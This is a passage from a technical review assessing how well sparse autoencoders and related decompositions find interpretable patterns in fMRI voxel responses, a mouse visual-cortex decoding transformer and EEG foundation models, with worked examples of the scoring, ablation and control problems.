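Wasserman and colleagues also decomposed each brain region separately, using 19 regions from V1 to areas associated with faces, bodies, places and words. Their SAE has the L1 penalty and ReLU described earlier. For comparison, they ran PCA, ICA and NMF, and treated each voxel as a pattern. Since voxels and PCA and ICA components can take negative values, they counted the positive and negative directions as separate candidates.

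To describe a pattern, the researchers collected the 16 images that activated it most, six with measured responses and ten with predicted ones. A vision-language model captioned each image, and a language model read the captions and proposed three to twelve phrases that applied to at least half of the images. The researchers did this only for the 40 patterns per region and method whose top images were most alike. After merging near-synonyms, they had a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth" and "stone building".

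BrainExplore next labelled every image with the concepts it showed. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, shortlisted 300 concepts per image. A smaller vision-language model then judged each one true or false, and rechecked the positives under stricter instructions. With these labels, a researcher can score any new pattern without another round of captions. Automated labelling of this dataset goes back at least to *Brain Dissection* (Sarch, Tarr and colleagues, 2023), which labelled parts of networks trained from scratch to predict the brain responses, whereas BrainExplore labels patterns of voxels.

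The alignment score for a pattern and a concept is

score = (share of the pattern's top images that show the concept) × (rarity factor, at most 2)

where the top images are the 0.2% that activate the pattern most. Take surfing. One person's measured responses, split in half, give about 5,000 images, so the top 0.2% is ten images. If three of the ten show surfing, the share is 0.3. A rare concept can receive the full factor of 2, which raises the score to 0.6, above the main threshold of 0.5. A concept with a factor of 1 would need six images out of ten.

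The predicted responses form a separate pool, and the top 120 images are taken from half of it, or about 60,000 images. The final score is the average of the two pools' scores. A pattern could therefore pass with a score of 0.55 if it scored 0.9 on predicted responses and 0.2 on real ones. With the full rarity factor, a score of 0.2 means that only one of ten real images matched.

Wasserman and colleagues used one half of the images to choose the best pattern for each concept and the other half to report its score. For the main SAE in the first participant, 25.0% of concepts passed on the ranking half but 15.7% passed on the evaluation half. The split also limits lucky matches for rare concepts. If 2% of photographs show a concept, the chance that ten random photographs include three or more examples is less than 0.1%. However, the evaluation images were new only to the labelling step, because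 the decompositions had been trained on about 10,000 measured responses per person, nearly all of the available data.

### Concepts found by each method

The table gives the number of concepts that had at least one sufficiently aligned pattern, averaged over the eight people. The SAE and ICA figures pool several runs of each method.

| Method | Real scans only, above 0.5 | Real scans only, above 0.8 | With predictions, above 0.5 | With predictions, above 0.8 |
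|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42.1 | 4.5 | 86.5 | 15.9 |
| PCA | 20.4 | 4.2 | 78.5 | 11.1 |
| NMF | 19.2 | 3.0 | 61.5 | 10.4 |
| ICA | 11.8 | 2.9 | 207.0 | 34.9 |
| SAE | 104.6 | 17.8 | 218.9 | 50.5 |
| SAE and ICA together | 104.5 | 17.9 | 250.1 | 58.0 |

The results from real scans are the best evidence for SAEs here, because neither training nor scoring used predicted responses. In all eight people, the SAE found more than twice as many concepts as single voxels did. Combining voxels reduces noise, which must account for some of this advantage, as it did for the clusters of Klindt and colleagues. But PCA and ICA also combine voxels, and they found fewer concepts than single voxels did.

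With predicted responses added, the SAE found on average 12 more concepts per person than ICA at the 0.5 threshold, with a standard error of about 11, so the two methods performed about equally well. ICA found more concepts in three people, all among the four who had completed every session. Wasserman and colleagues suggest that ICA needs a lot of data before its components become stable. This pattern fits that explanation, though eight people are too few to be sure. At the stricter threshold, the SAE found more concepts in seven of the eight people. Each method also found concepts that the other missed, which is why the two combined reached 250.

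The early visual areas scored poorly with every method. In the first participant, a single SAE matched 0.6% of concepts in V1 and 14.5% in the extrastriate body area (EBA), a region that responds to bodies and actions. The dictionary consists of phrases that a language model wrote about captions, and few captions mention the angle or position of an edge. The low score in V1 therefore doesn't show that sparse coding fails there, in the area for which Olshausen and Field developed it.

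*BrainExplore* also reports thousands of interpretable patterns, a figure that needs more caution than the number of concepts. To avoid counting duplicates, the researchers dropped any pattern whose voxel weights correlated above 0.5 with those of a better one. In the first participant, with predictions included, this left:

| Method (single run) | Patterns above 0.5 | Patterns above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
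| Single voxels | 5,905 | 291 |
| PCA | 76 | 6 |
| NMF | 19 | 2 |
| ICA | 226 | 44 |
| SAE | 8,858 | 286 |

The SAE's 8,858 patterns covered only about 210 concepts, or roughly 42 patterns per concept. Some repetition is natural because several regions can respond to the same concept, but with 19 regions, one pattern per region would give at most 19 per concept. ICA covered about 240 concepts with 226 patterns, which is possible because one pattern can match several concepts, such as "surfing", "surfboard" and "waves". At the stricter threshold, there were as many single voxels as SAE patterns.

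Chance also affects the pattern counts more than the concept counts. Suppose 40% of all photographs show a concept such as "outdoor", and its rarity factor is 1. Ten random images will include six or more outdoor scenes about 17% of the time, so many patterns in a large, meaningless set would pass. With 120 images, the chance of passing falls to about 1%. This may be why adding predictions to the real scans reduced the number of passing patterns from 1,045 to 76 for PCA and from 17,242 to 8,858 for the SAE.

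### Sparsity and dictionary size

SAEs differ from the older methods in their sparsity penalty and dictionary size. Wasserman and colleagues varied these separately in the first participant. The table shows the percentage of concepts above 0.5 on the ranking half, so the figures are higher than the final results and mainly useful for comparison with each other.

| Sparsity penalty | Half a latent per voxel | One per voxel | Two per voxel | Four per voxel |
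|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 14.4% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 19.8% | 21.1% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |

Sparsity had a larger effect than the number of latents. Raising the penalty from zero to 4 added between 6 and 10 percentage points, whereas multiplying the number of latents by eight at the strongest penalty added only 3. At the 0.8 threshold, the same increase in latents raised the result from 3.6% to 3.8%. A sparse dictionary with half as many latents as voxels also did better than one eight times larger with no penalty.

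This agrees with the motor cortex results, where sparsity helped choose good axes and there was little sign that a large dictionary was needed. However, the smallest SAE in the table could already be overcomplete for the data, so the comparison is not quite a test of overcompleteness. Neighbouring voxels have similar responses, so a region with 2,000 voxels may vary along far fewer than 1,000 directions.

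### Patterns from the brain or from the encoder

The predicted responses come from the encoder in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024), a network trained to estimate how each voxel would respond to any image. The encoder takes features from five layers of DINOv2, an existing vision network trained on images without brain data, and slightly adapts them to the brain responses. Each voxel in each person has its own list of 256 numbers, learned from that person's scans. All other weights are shared across voxels and people.

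For each voxel, the encoder first selects the relevant parts of the image and collects their features in a list f. The prediction is then

r = e · (Kᵀf)

where e is the voxel's list of 256 numbers and K is a shared matrix that links those numbers to image features. The expression in brackets is also a list of 256 numbers. If all the voxels in a region drew on the same parts of the image, this second list would be the same for all of them. The predictions for thousands of voxels would then vary along at most 256 directions, and those directions would be combinations of DINOv2's features. Real voxels differ in which parts of the image affect them, so the limit is not exact, but it shows how strongly the encoder can shape what a decomposition finds.

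The encoder is accurate by the standards of the field. On pictures not used in training, it explained 69% of the variance not due to noise, averaged over four people, compared with 49% for a simple regression on DINOv2's features. Its predictions have no scanner noise, which makes them easier to decompose than real scans, but they omit anything in the brain's response that DINOv2's features cannot express. Wasserman and colleagues found that the predictions and real scans differed enough to need separate SAE encoders with a shared dictionary, because the predictions for noisy voxels were close to zero.

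One of their supplementary analyses helps to separate the brain from the encoder. They trained each method on the real and predicted responses together, then scored the patterns on real responses alone. In the first participant, the share of concepts above 0.5 was:

| Method | Trained and scored on real responses | Trained on both, scored on real responses | Trained and scored on both |
|---|---|---|---|
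| ICA, single run | 0.8% | 10.4% | 18.1% |
| SAE, single run | 5.6% | 5.6% | 15.7% |
| SAE, several runs | 6.0% | 8.2% | 17.4% |

When predicted responses were added to the training data, ICA found patterns that matched concepts in the participant's own scans at 13 times the earlier rate, so these patterns cannot be just artifacts of the encoder. The extra training data did not improve the single SAE's results on real responses, and its whole improvement came from adding predicted responses to the scoring. On real responses, ICA also did nearly twice as well as the single SAE. The SAE's advantage in the first results table therefore holds when a researcher has only real scans, but may disappear when a good encoder can supply more training data.

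Even so, a match on real scans does not show that the region itself distinguishes images by that pattern. DINOv2 probably separates surfers from skateboarders, and a decomposition of its predictions could inherit the distinction even if the brain region represented only body posture and background. To measure this effect, researchers could replace each voxel with a random mixture of DINOv2's features, add realistic noise, refit the encoder and repeat the analysis. If the artificial voxels produced almost as many labelled patterns, most of the patterns found in the real scans would reflect DINOv2 and the photographs. A similar control with random networks weakened part of the evidence for interpretable clusters.

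### Whether the labels name what drives the response

The patterns that Wasserman and colleagues highlight are much more specific than the five components of Khosla and colleagues. In EBA they include surfing, soccer, tennis, frisbee, jumping, tooth brushing, hands and neckwear. In the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, they include landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture. The soccer, frisbee and jumping patterns came from ICA rather than an SAE. Many of the patterns also match objects on COCO's list. Participants saw many pictures of tennis rackets and toothbrushes but few of violin playing, for example, so the patterns found partly reflect what the collection's designers chose to include. *BrainExplore* has no equivalent of the balanced nine-category test that supported the food component.

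A more basic problem is that a label describes what a pattern's top images have in common, but the response may depend on something else that appears with it. Surfing pictures, for example, also contain water, a lone person and an unusual pose. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, introduced a test for this. For each of 260 concepts, AI models generated pictures of the concept, related pictures without it, and edited versions that removed the concept but kept the rest of the scene. An encoder then predicted the brain's response to each picture.

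When Golbari and colleagues located concepts by strong activation alone, about 70% of the resulting regions failed. One was a surfing region that an earlier project had presented as a discovery. It responded almost as strongly to related pictures and edited versions, and was probably detecting water, people or body pose. When the team instead chose voxels by how specific their responses were, the failure rate fell to 23%.

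The 70% figure does not apply directly to BrainExplore, because Golbari and colleagues tested groups of voxels chosen for their activation, not SAE patterns. Their test is also strict, since it compares the average response to a concept with the ten strongest responses to related pictures. Suppose a voxel's responses average 2 for a concept and 1 for related pictures, with a standard deviation of 1 for the related pictures. The ten strongest of 100 responses to related pictures would average about 2.75, so the voxel would fail this part of the test despite a real preference for the concept. The failures also depend heavily on predicted responses to generated images. For the earlier project's method, the average difference from related pictures was −0.44 on generated images but +0.27 on real scans. Even so, BrainExplore's alignment score would not detect a false label of this kind, and nobody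 knows how many of BrainExplore's patterns would pass the test.

The food component shows that a label can be wrong even after careful checks. Khosla and colleagues had tested the label by comparing food with visually similar objects, cool-coloured food with warm-coloured objects, and colour pictures with greyscale ones. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher then scanned six new people for *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* (2024). The component again responded more to food than to other things in natural photographs, in colour or greyscale, and somewhat more in pictures of tabletops. But it showed no preference for food when the researchers cut the objects out and placed them on a white background. They concluded that the component's selectivity may depend on the surrounding context.

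*Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* instead proposes that the visual cortex treats food as one kind of object that people grasp and bring towards themselves. It points out that studies of the Natural Scenes Dataset reported no selectivity for tools, although the photographs include scissors and cutlery. The meaning of the food component is still disputed after intensive study, so a label such as "tied neckwear", which rests on a few dozen top images and no controlled comparison, is best treated as a hypothesis for a new experiment. The edited images would make that experiment fairly easy, since researchers could measure how much an SAE latent changes when an editing model removes the tie.

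### Compactness and agreement between people

SAE patterns looked more compact on the surface of the brain than ICA patterns, which were often scattered, although neither method received the voxels' locations. This evidence comes from comparing maps side by side, without a measurement across all the patterns. Compact patterns are biologically plausible because neurons with similar preferences tend to lie close together. However, neighbouring voxels also share blood vessels and some of their noise, and an SAE with many latents could reduce its sparsity penalty by giving each small neighbourhood its own latent. Comparing the average distance between the strongest voxels in patterns that match real concepts and in patterns that match none would help to distinguish shared neural preferences from this effect.

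Wasserman and colleagues also compared the results with what neuroscientists already know about each region. A language model listed the concepts that fit a region's accepted function, such as "smiling face" for a face area, and the researchers counted how many had a matching pattern there. The proportions were high in most regions. However, this check does not penalise unexpected concepts, and it leaves out any concept that reached the threshold in fewer than three people.

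To measure agreement between people about a region, the researchers divided the number of concepts found in everyone being compared by the total number of different concepts found. If one person has 40 concepts and another has 50, and 30 are the same, the overlap is 30 out of 60, or 0.5. They compared this with the overlap between randomly chosen regions. Most regions exceeded chance, but the occipital face area, the retrosplenial cortex (a scene region) and the visual word form area did not, whether the comparison involved two, four or all eight people. The result for the visual word form area is surprising, because text was one of the five components that Khosla and colleagues found consistently. The area may be too small or too noisy for fine distinctions to be reliable, even though its general preference for text is clear.

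Individual SAE patterns from the first participant also had counterparts in other participants. Their top images overlapped modestly, with more overlap between regions that have similar functions. But the participants saw mostly different photographs, so comparing top images relies largely on predicted responses. The encoder that produced these predictions uses the same DINOv2 features and shared weights for everyone, which accounts for some of the agreement. Khosla and colleagues avoided this problem by matching components on real responses to photographs their participants shared. Wasserman and colleagues could do the same with SAEs trained only on real scans, using the roughly 1,000 shared photographs, but a latent that responds to one photograph in 500 would have only about two examples to match.

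## Sparse autoencoders inside models trained on brain recordings

BrainExplore decomposed voxel responses and used a neural network only to generate more of them. Other researchers fit the SAE to the internal activity of a network trained on brain recordings. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues did this in *Beyond Black Boxes* with a model of mouse visual cortex, and others have since used models of human EEG and fMRI. In the mouse and EEG models, the SAEs preserved most of the information the models needed for their tasks, but it is less clear what individual latents represent. The labels for the mouse model's latents are based largely on the model's own predictions. In the EEG models, most of the apparent preference for one brain rhythm disappeared once researchers controlled for how much they had changed the signal.

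### The layer that the autoencoder reads

The mouse model, POYO+, is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Azabou, Pan and colleagues trained it on calcium imaging from 256 mice in the Allen Brain Observatory, a public dataset (*Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions*, 2025). The mice watched gratings, photographs and films while microscopes recorded more than 100,000 neurons in six visual areas. POYO+ learned 12 decoding tasks at once, such as estimating the direction of a moving grating or the animal's running speed.

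Combining recordings helps because most are small. Half the sessions had fewer than 62 neurons, and some had only five. An earlier version of the model, trained on all the grating sessions, identified grating direction correctly 49.0% of the time, compared with 38.3% for simple networks trained on one session each.

POYO+ first turns each neuron's fluorescence at each moment into a vector, which includes a learned code for that neuron. Attention layers, which compute weighted averages with weights that depend on the data, then compress these vectors into a smaller set. A last attention layer extracts what a particular task needs and produces

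y = t + s + a

where t is a learned vector for the task, s is a learned vector for the recording session, and a is the information gathered from the neural activity. A separate linear layer for each task converts y into a prediction.

Freeman and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on y, which had 64 entries in their version of the model. The dictionary had 192 latents, three times as many. They treated every time step as a separate data point and used the outputs for all types of stimulus. After training, they placed the SAE between y and the final linear layer, so every prediction passed through it. They tried keeping between 5 and 30 latents active and got the best result with 20, which explained 88.5% of the variance in y.

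| What the model predicts | POYO+ alone | With the SAE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grating direction (accuracy) | About 45% | Just above 40% | 12.5% |
| Temporal frequency (accuracy) | About 45% | Just above 40% | 20% |
| Running speed (R²) | About 0.57 | About 0.52 | 0 |

The SAE therefore preserved most of what the model could decode, though decoding was slightly but consistently worse. However, its code is not very sparse. About a tenth of the latents are active at any moment, a far larger share than in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the layer held 192 features with 20 active at a time, the compressed-sensing formula k ln(n/k) would give about 45 dimensions, which must then be multiplied by a constant. The layer's 64 dimensions would be enough only if that constant were below about 1.4.

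### What the tuning maps measure

The researchers labeled the latents using V1 recordings made while the mice watched drifting gratings. Each grating moved in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies (the number of stripes that pass a point each second), giving 40 combinations. V1 is a sensible place to start because neuroscientists already know a lot about how its neurons respond to gratings.

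They mapped each latent's activity across the 40 combinations and calculated the share in which it passed a threshold. The median share was about 0.4 for the SAE's latents and 0.9 for the 64 original entries of y. In one example, a cluster of 14 latents responded almost only to gratings moving at 270 degrees, while a cluster of 18 original entries responded broadly.

The maps weight each trial by the probabilities that POYO+ assigned to each direction and frequency, rather than using the grating the mouse actually saw, and the model was wrong on more than half of the trials. If POYO+ often confuses leftward and rightward gratings, which have the same orientation, a latent that pushes the prediction towards "right" would get a map centred on rightward motion, even if it was equally active when the mouse saw leftward motion. The researchers reduced this problem by restricting part of the calculation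 to trials on which the model was more than 50% confident. They could have removed it by using the true directions, which the dataset records for every trial.

A median of 0.4 is also fairly broad, since it means the typical latent covered about 16 of the 40 combinations. A latent selective for one direction at every temporal frequency would cover 5, or 0.125, and a latent selective for one frequency in every direction would cover 8, or 0.2. Some of the latents may serve other tasks, such as running speed, and there is no reason to expect these to be selective for gratings.

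Part of the gap between 0.4 and 0.9 probably comes from the TopK rule itself. The original entries are almost never exactly zero, but the rule sets nine out of ten latents to zero at each moment. Doing so would tend to shrink the measured range of almost any set of directions. The study compares the latents only with the original entries. Comparing them with ICA on the same 64 entries, or with a TopK code that uses random patterns, would show how much of the selectivity the learned dictionary adds.

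### Ablating latents for a direction

Freeman and colleagues then tested the labels by ablation. They set the latents tuned to 0 degrees to zero and passed the remaining activity to the final layer. Accuracy for gratings at 0 degrees fell sharply, while accuracy for other directions hardly changed. The same thing happened across 12 separately trained SAEs.

This is good evidence that the SAE separates the model's outputs. But the test is easier than it looks, because only a linear layer follows the SAE. If u is the list of weights that the layer uses for 0 degrees, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary's patterns, the score for 0 degrees is

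score = z₁(u · d₁) + z₂(u · d₂) + … + constant

Each latent adds its strength times a fixed number to the score for each direction. Suppose a latent has strength 2, and its fixed number is 1.5 for 0 degrees and 0 for the other directions. Setting the latent to zero lowers the score for 0 degrees by 3, which divides the odds of that answer against any other by e³, or about 20. The tuning map had already picked out latents that were active when the model predicted 0 degrees, so the map and the ablation both measure nearly the same weights. An ablation several layers earlier would be a harder test, because later layers could compensate for the missing latents or spread the damage to other directions.

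The layer's position also matters for the labels. Training had already made y encode direction and temporal frequency, so it is unsurprising that an SAE found latents for them. To test how much the latents depend on this training, a researcher could sort the 40 grating combinations into eight arbitrary groups and retrain POYO+ to predict the group. If an SAE then found equally clean latents for the arbitrary groups, the original latents would mainly reflect the choice of labels. If it still found latents tuned to directions instead, that would be better evidence of structure in the recordings.

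### Cell types that never share a recording

The most surprising latents relate to cell type, which POYO+ was not trained to predict. The Allen mice belong to 13 genetic lines, and in each line only certain kinds of neuron carry the fluorescent protein. Freeman and colleagues focused on two kinds of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP cells, named after molecules they produce.

POYO+'s internal vectors contained information about genetic line before anyone added an SAE. Azabou and colleagues averaged these vectors over each session and trained a linear classifier to identify the line. It was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a classifier that used basic statistics of the neurons' activity, such as the time between calcium events. Accuracy was 39.6% with vectors from a version of POYO+ trained only on gratings, so learning many tasks seems to help separate the lines.

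Freeman and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the SAE latents and identified those with a reliably positive weight for SST. When they set these latents to zero, accuracy for SST fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while accuracy for VIP did not change significantly. They acknowledge that the ablation left some information about SST, and explain that some latents carry mixed information about SST and VIP. If the classifier was choosing among all 13 lines, chance accuracy would be about 0.08, so a great deal of information about SST remained.

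As with grating direction, the drop in SST accuracy is unsurprising given how the researchers selected the latents, since removing inputs that count towards "SST" must lower its score. Removing them also makes the classifier less likely to mistake a VIP recording for an SST one. The stable VIP accuracy does suggest that the removed latents carried little weight for VIP. To show that the effect is specific, the researchers would need to remove equally active latents chosen at random, and retrain the classifier to see whether other latents still identify SST.

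Azabou and colleagues note that researchers typically record only one type of cell in a single mouse. The model therefore rarely, if ever, had to separate SST activity from VIP activity within one recording. An "SST latent" is active in recordings from SST mice, but those recordings may also differ from others in the number of neurons, their depth or the brightness of the signal, so the latent could reflect these differences instead of cell type.

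The session vector s is another possible shortcut. Training adjusts it separately for each session, so sessions with similar responses could end up with similar vectors. Because s is part of y, a latent could identify SST mice without using any neural activity from the moment in question. This shortcut cannot explain the 67.9% in the earlier analysis, which used vectors from before s enters the model. A classifier trained on s alone would show how much s contributes to the SAE result.

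The sample is also smaller than it looks from the number of time points. The Allen collection has 144 drifting-grating recordings from V1, or about 11 per genetic line if the lines were equally common. Freeman and colleagues kept each session within one of three cross-validation folds, but they did not group sessions by mouse, so one session from an animal could be in the training set and another in the test set. A classifier might then get the cell type right by recognising the mouse.

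They also tried to connect the latents to known biology. VIP cells tend to be suppressed by drifting gratings, so the researchers predicted that VIP-related latents would have more negative weights than SST-related latents in a classifier of grating direction. This was true in all eight SAEs. But a latent can also get negative weights because it is selective. One that is active only for gratings at 90 degrees is evidence against the other seven directions, so a classifier will usually give it one positive weight and seven negative ones. The result may show that VIP-related latents are more selective, but it is weak evidence about whether the cells are inhibited. The eight SAEs also share one POYO+ model and one set of mice, so their agreement shows that SAE training is stable but does not replicate the biological finding.

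### Ablating a model and perturbing a brain

Freeman and colleagues compare their ablations to lesion experiments, in which neuroscientists damage or silence part of a brain and observe what the animal can no longer do. Setting a latent to zero, however, changes only how the model processes the recording. The result shows which internal directions the model uses to predict the grating, but it doesn't show that the mouse uses the same information to see, because a decoder can use any signal that correlates with the stimulus.

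Silencing real neurons also has effects that an ablation near the end of a decoder cannot reproduce. VIP cells work largely by inhibiting other inhibitory cells, including SST cells. If a researcher silences VIP cells with light, SST cells will probably become more active, and the change will spread to the rest of the circuit. In the model, removing the SST latents left VIP decoding intact. That is reasonable for a classifier, but it would poorly predict the effect of silencing real SST cells, because they are connected to VIP cells.

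Encoding models of neurons, often called digital twins, are closer to the brain in this respect because their output is the activity itself. But models that predict this activity equally well can still differ internally. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of a mouse V1 model on the same recordings from three mice. Two versions predicted the neurons about equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. Yet a linear classifier using their internal activity identified a grating's orientation 77.6% of the time in one and 61.4% in the other. An SAE could find clear orientation latents in the first model and poor ones in the second, although the recordings give almost no reason to prefer either.

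Prediction constrains the models to some extent. Across the eight versions, those that predicted neurons better also tended to make orientation easier to read (correlation 0.79). But Lima and colleagues caution that such models do not describe the mechanisms of cortical circuits.

A latent could still guide an experiment in mice, though the present results don't include one. To find the neurons a latent depends on, researchers could remove one neuron at a time from POYO+'s input and measure how much the latent changes. They could then silence those neurons in a mouse that has learned to distinguish grating directions, and silence an equally active set of other neurons as a control. If performance fell only for the direction on the latent's label, the latent would have predicted something about the mouse's behavior.

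### Clinical labels in EEG models

EEG foundation models learn from large collections of scalp recordings, usually by filling in hidden parts. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied three of them. SleepFM learned from 585,000 hours of sleep recordings that included heart, muscle and breathing signals. REVE learned from 60,000 hours of EEG, and LaBraM from 2,500. The researchers then trained all three further to separate normal from abnormal recordings, using clinical EEG from 3,036 people, about 30% of whom had an abnormal recording.

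They fitted TopK SAEs to every layer and tried dictionaries from 1 to 64 times the size of the layer. Their selection rule favoured latents linked to a single clinical concept and penalised inactive or uninformative ones. The most common choice was an eightfold expansion with 64 active latents. To see what the SAEs lost, they replaced a layer's activity with its reconstruction and measured how well the model still detected abnormal recordings. The scores below are AUCs, where chance is 0.5, and the SAE scores are averaged over layers.

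| Model | Values per vector | Latents at eightfold expansion | Score without SAE | Score with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 128 | 1,024 | 0.954 | 0.951 |
| REVE | 512 | 4,096 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| LaBraM | 200 | 1,600 | 0.939 | 0.933 |

The largest drop in any layer was 0.017. This is a better result than POYO+'s, but the test is easier. A yes-or-no decision can depend on a single direction in the activity, so an SAE could preserve the decision while describing everything else badly. The codes are also dense, with 64 latents active. Even before multiplying by its constant, the compressed-sensing formula gives about 177 dimensions for SleepFM and 206 for LaBraM, more than either model has. If as many features were really active as latents, the theory would not guarantee their recovery in these two models. Only REVE has more dimensions than the formula requires, with 512 against 266.

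Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues then tested five concepts: abnormality, age, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. For each concept, they found the direction in the model's activity that best separated the two groups, such as normal and abnormal recordings. They ranked the latents by how closely their patterns aligned with this direction. Starting with the highest-ranked latent, they replaced each latent's value in a recording with its average in the opposite group. At each step, they used two fixed classifiers to measure how much information remained about the target concept and about one other concept.

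An edit is selective if the target concept's score falls while the other concept's score stays high. The researchers averaged the gap between the two scores over the whole sequence and subtracted the gap they got from replacing latents in random order. Suppose the target's score averages 0.60 and the other concept's averages 0.80, a gap of 0.20. If random replacement produces a gap of 0.05, the excess selectivity is 0.15. A value near zero means the chosen latents were no more specific than random ones.

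The labels had mixed success:

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model encodes the concept, and the edit is selective | Abnormality and age in SleepFM's later layers; anti-seizure medication in LaBraM's last layer |
| The model encodes the concept, but the edit is not selective | Abnormality in REVE; age in LaBraM's fourth layer; psychiatric medication in SleepFM's first layer |
| The model encodes the concept only weakly | Sex in all three models |

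In the worst cases, which Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call "wrecking-ball" interventions, both scores collapsed together. Changing a latent could cause this even if it had looked specific in ordinary recordings. REVE had the largest dictionary at this setting and lost almost nothing in reconstruction, but its latents still didn't work as separate controls for abnormality and age.

The successes are also limited because each test checked only one other concept, usually abnormality. An edit that removed age and spared abnormality might have damaged many things nobody measured. Further training on abnormal recordings had also made abnormality prominent in all three models. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge that their method checks concepts chosen in advance and doesn't discover new ones.

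To show edits as changes in brain signals, the researchers trained a small network to translate the models' internal vectors into the strength of each frequency. In one example from SleepFM, an abnormal recording had too much slow activity and a weak peak in the alpha band, around 10 cycles per second. Replacing 164 of the 1,024 latents with their normal averages brought the whole spectrum within the normal range.

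The procedure itself produces much of this movement, because replacing all 1,024 latents would turn every recording into the average normal one. The interesting result is that replacing 164 was enough, but the example doesn't compare them with 164 random latents. The translation also recovers only the strength of each frequency, not its timing, so it can't show whether the edit removed epileptiform discharges, which clinicians recognise by their sharp shape. About three quarters of the abnormal recordings contained these discharges.

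### Alpha waves and the size of an edit

Another way to label a latent is to remove a feature from the input and see whether the latent responds. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, found that this test can mislead, because a latent may respond simply because the edit changed the signal a lot, not because it removed that particular feature.

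They tested SAEs in two EEG models, REVE and CBraMod, and in DINOv3, a vision model that received each EEG recording as an image. They used three datasets and three depths in each model, for a total of 27 combinations. In each combination, they filtered out the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) and compared the effect with that of filtering out an equally wide band from 30 to 34 Hz. They measured the absolute change in how often each latent activated and averaged it over all latents.

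Removing alpha had a larger effect in all 27 combinations, by a factor of 7.33 on average. But EEG is much stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the signal 3.4 to 8.3 times as much, depending on the dataset. Removing alpha also had a larger effect in DINOv3, even though it is a vision model.

To make the comparison fair, Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit on each trial until both edits changed the signal by the same amount. If removing alpha moved the signal eight times as far as removing the control band, they removed only an eighth of the alpha. This adjustment reduced the average ratio from 7.33 to 1.42, and 19 of the 27 combinations remained above 1. The table shows averages over the three depths.

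| Model | Imagined movement | Mental arithmetic | Imagined speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | 1.62 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
| CBraMod | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.39 |

Both EEG models scored higher than DINOv3 on every dataset. This suggests that training on EEG produced some sensitivity to alpha, although the models also differ in architecture and, on two of the datasets, in dictionary size relative to the layer. The sensitivity is clearest in REVE, where all nine combinations had ratios above 1. The three datasets' test recordings came from only 2, 4 and 15 people, so the exact ratios could easily change with a new sample.

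The result also depends on how the size of an edit is measured. When Cao and colleagues instead divided the original responses by the amount of spectral energy removed, the average ratio was 0.28, and none of the 27 combinations was above 1. They treat the result from the matched edits as the main one because matching equalises the inputs before the SAE responds, but no measure of edit size is obviously the right one.

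Even the remaining sensitivity does not show that any particular latent represents alpha. The ratio averages over the whole dictionary, and the TopK rule keeps a fixed number of latents active. If removing alpha silences one latent, another must take its place, even if the second has nothing to do with alpha. Cao and colleagues therefore checked whether the latents that responded most selectively to alpha removal followed the amount of alpha in unedited recordings. Their average correlation with alpha strength was −0.07, and it was negative in 23 of the 27 combinations. Ignoring the sign, the average was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for latents with similar overall activity. This difference appeared in all 27 combinations, which suggests some connection with alpha, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variance. These latents might track alpha in one part of the scalp or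 in short bursts, but the results do not support simply labelling them "alpha latents".

The size of the change in the model's activity may also affect the clinical tests of Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen latents, but this may not change the activity by the same amount. They partly address this problem by measuring two concepts after the same edit, since a large but unspecific change should damage both.

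Researchers can study what an EEG model uses by testing for known measurements instead of training an SAE. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) does this with 63 measurements that EEG specialists already use, such as the strength of each frequency band. For three models and five clinical tasks, it tests whether a linear function can read each measurement from the model's activity. It then erases the directions that carry the measurement and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. A measurement counts as used only if erasing its directions hurts performance more than erasing random ones.

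Of the 945 combinations of model, task and measurement, 89.6% passed the first test. In 68.6%, the model also relied on the information, while in the other 21.1% the information could be read but removing it had no confirmed effect. A latent's correlation with a clinical measurement is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that measurement. Simple classifiers based on the confirmed measurements recovered an average of 79% of the models' advantage over random inputs, with nearly 100% for detecting depression but 56% for stress. An SAE would be most useful for the part that familiar measurements don't explain, particularly in the stress task. The controls here have a weakness too, because erasing a prominent signal such as alpha strength may change the model's activity more than removing random directions does.

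### Labels that belong to a person

*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this audit did not examine whether the models recognise individual people. Age, sex and diagnosis usually stay the same throughout a recording, so, as with cell types in mice, a latent that responds to a few individuals may appear to respond to a trait they share. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues had recordings from thousands of people and kept each person's entirely in either the training or the test set, so this risk is smaller for their results than for the SST latents.

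Equipment can cause similar confusion. *GeoSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to models of brain anatomy scans, cites earlier evidence that such models often encode the scanner's manufacturer and the hospital along with signs of disease. Ageing and neurodegeneration also change the brain in overlapping ways. A latent labelled "dementia" might therefore respond to old age or to a particular scanner.

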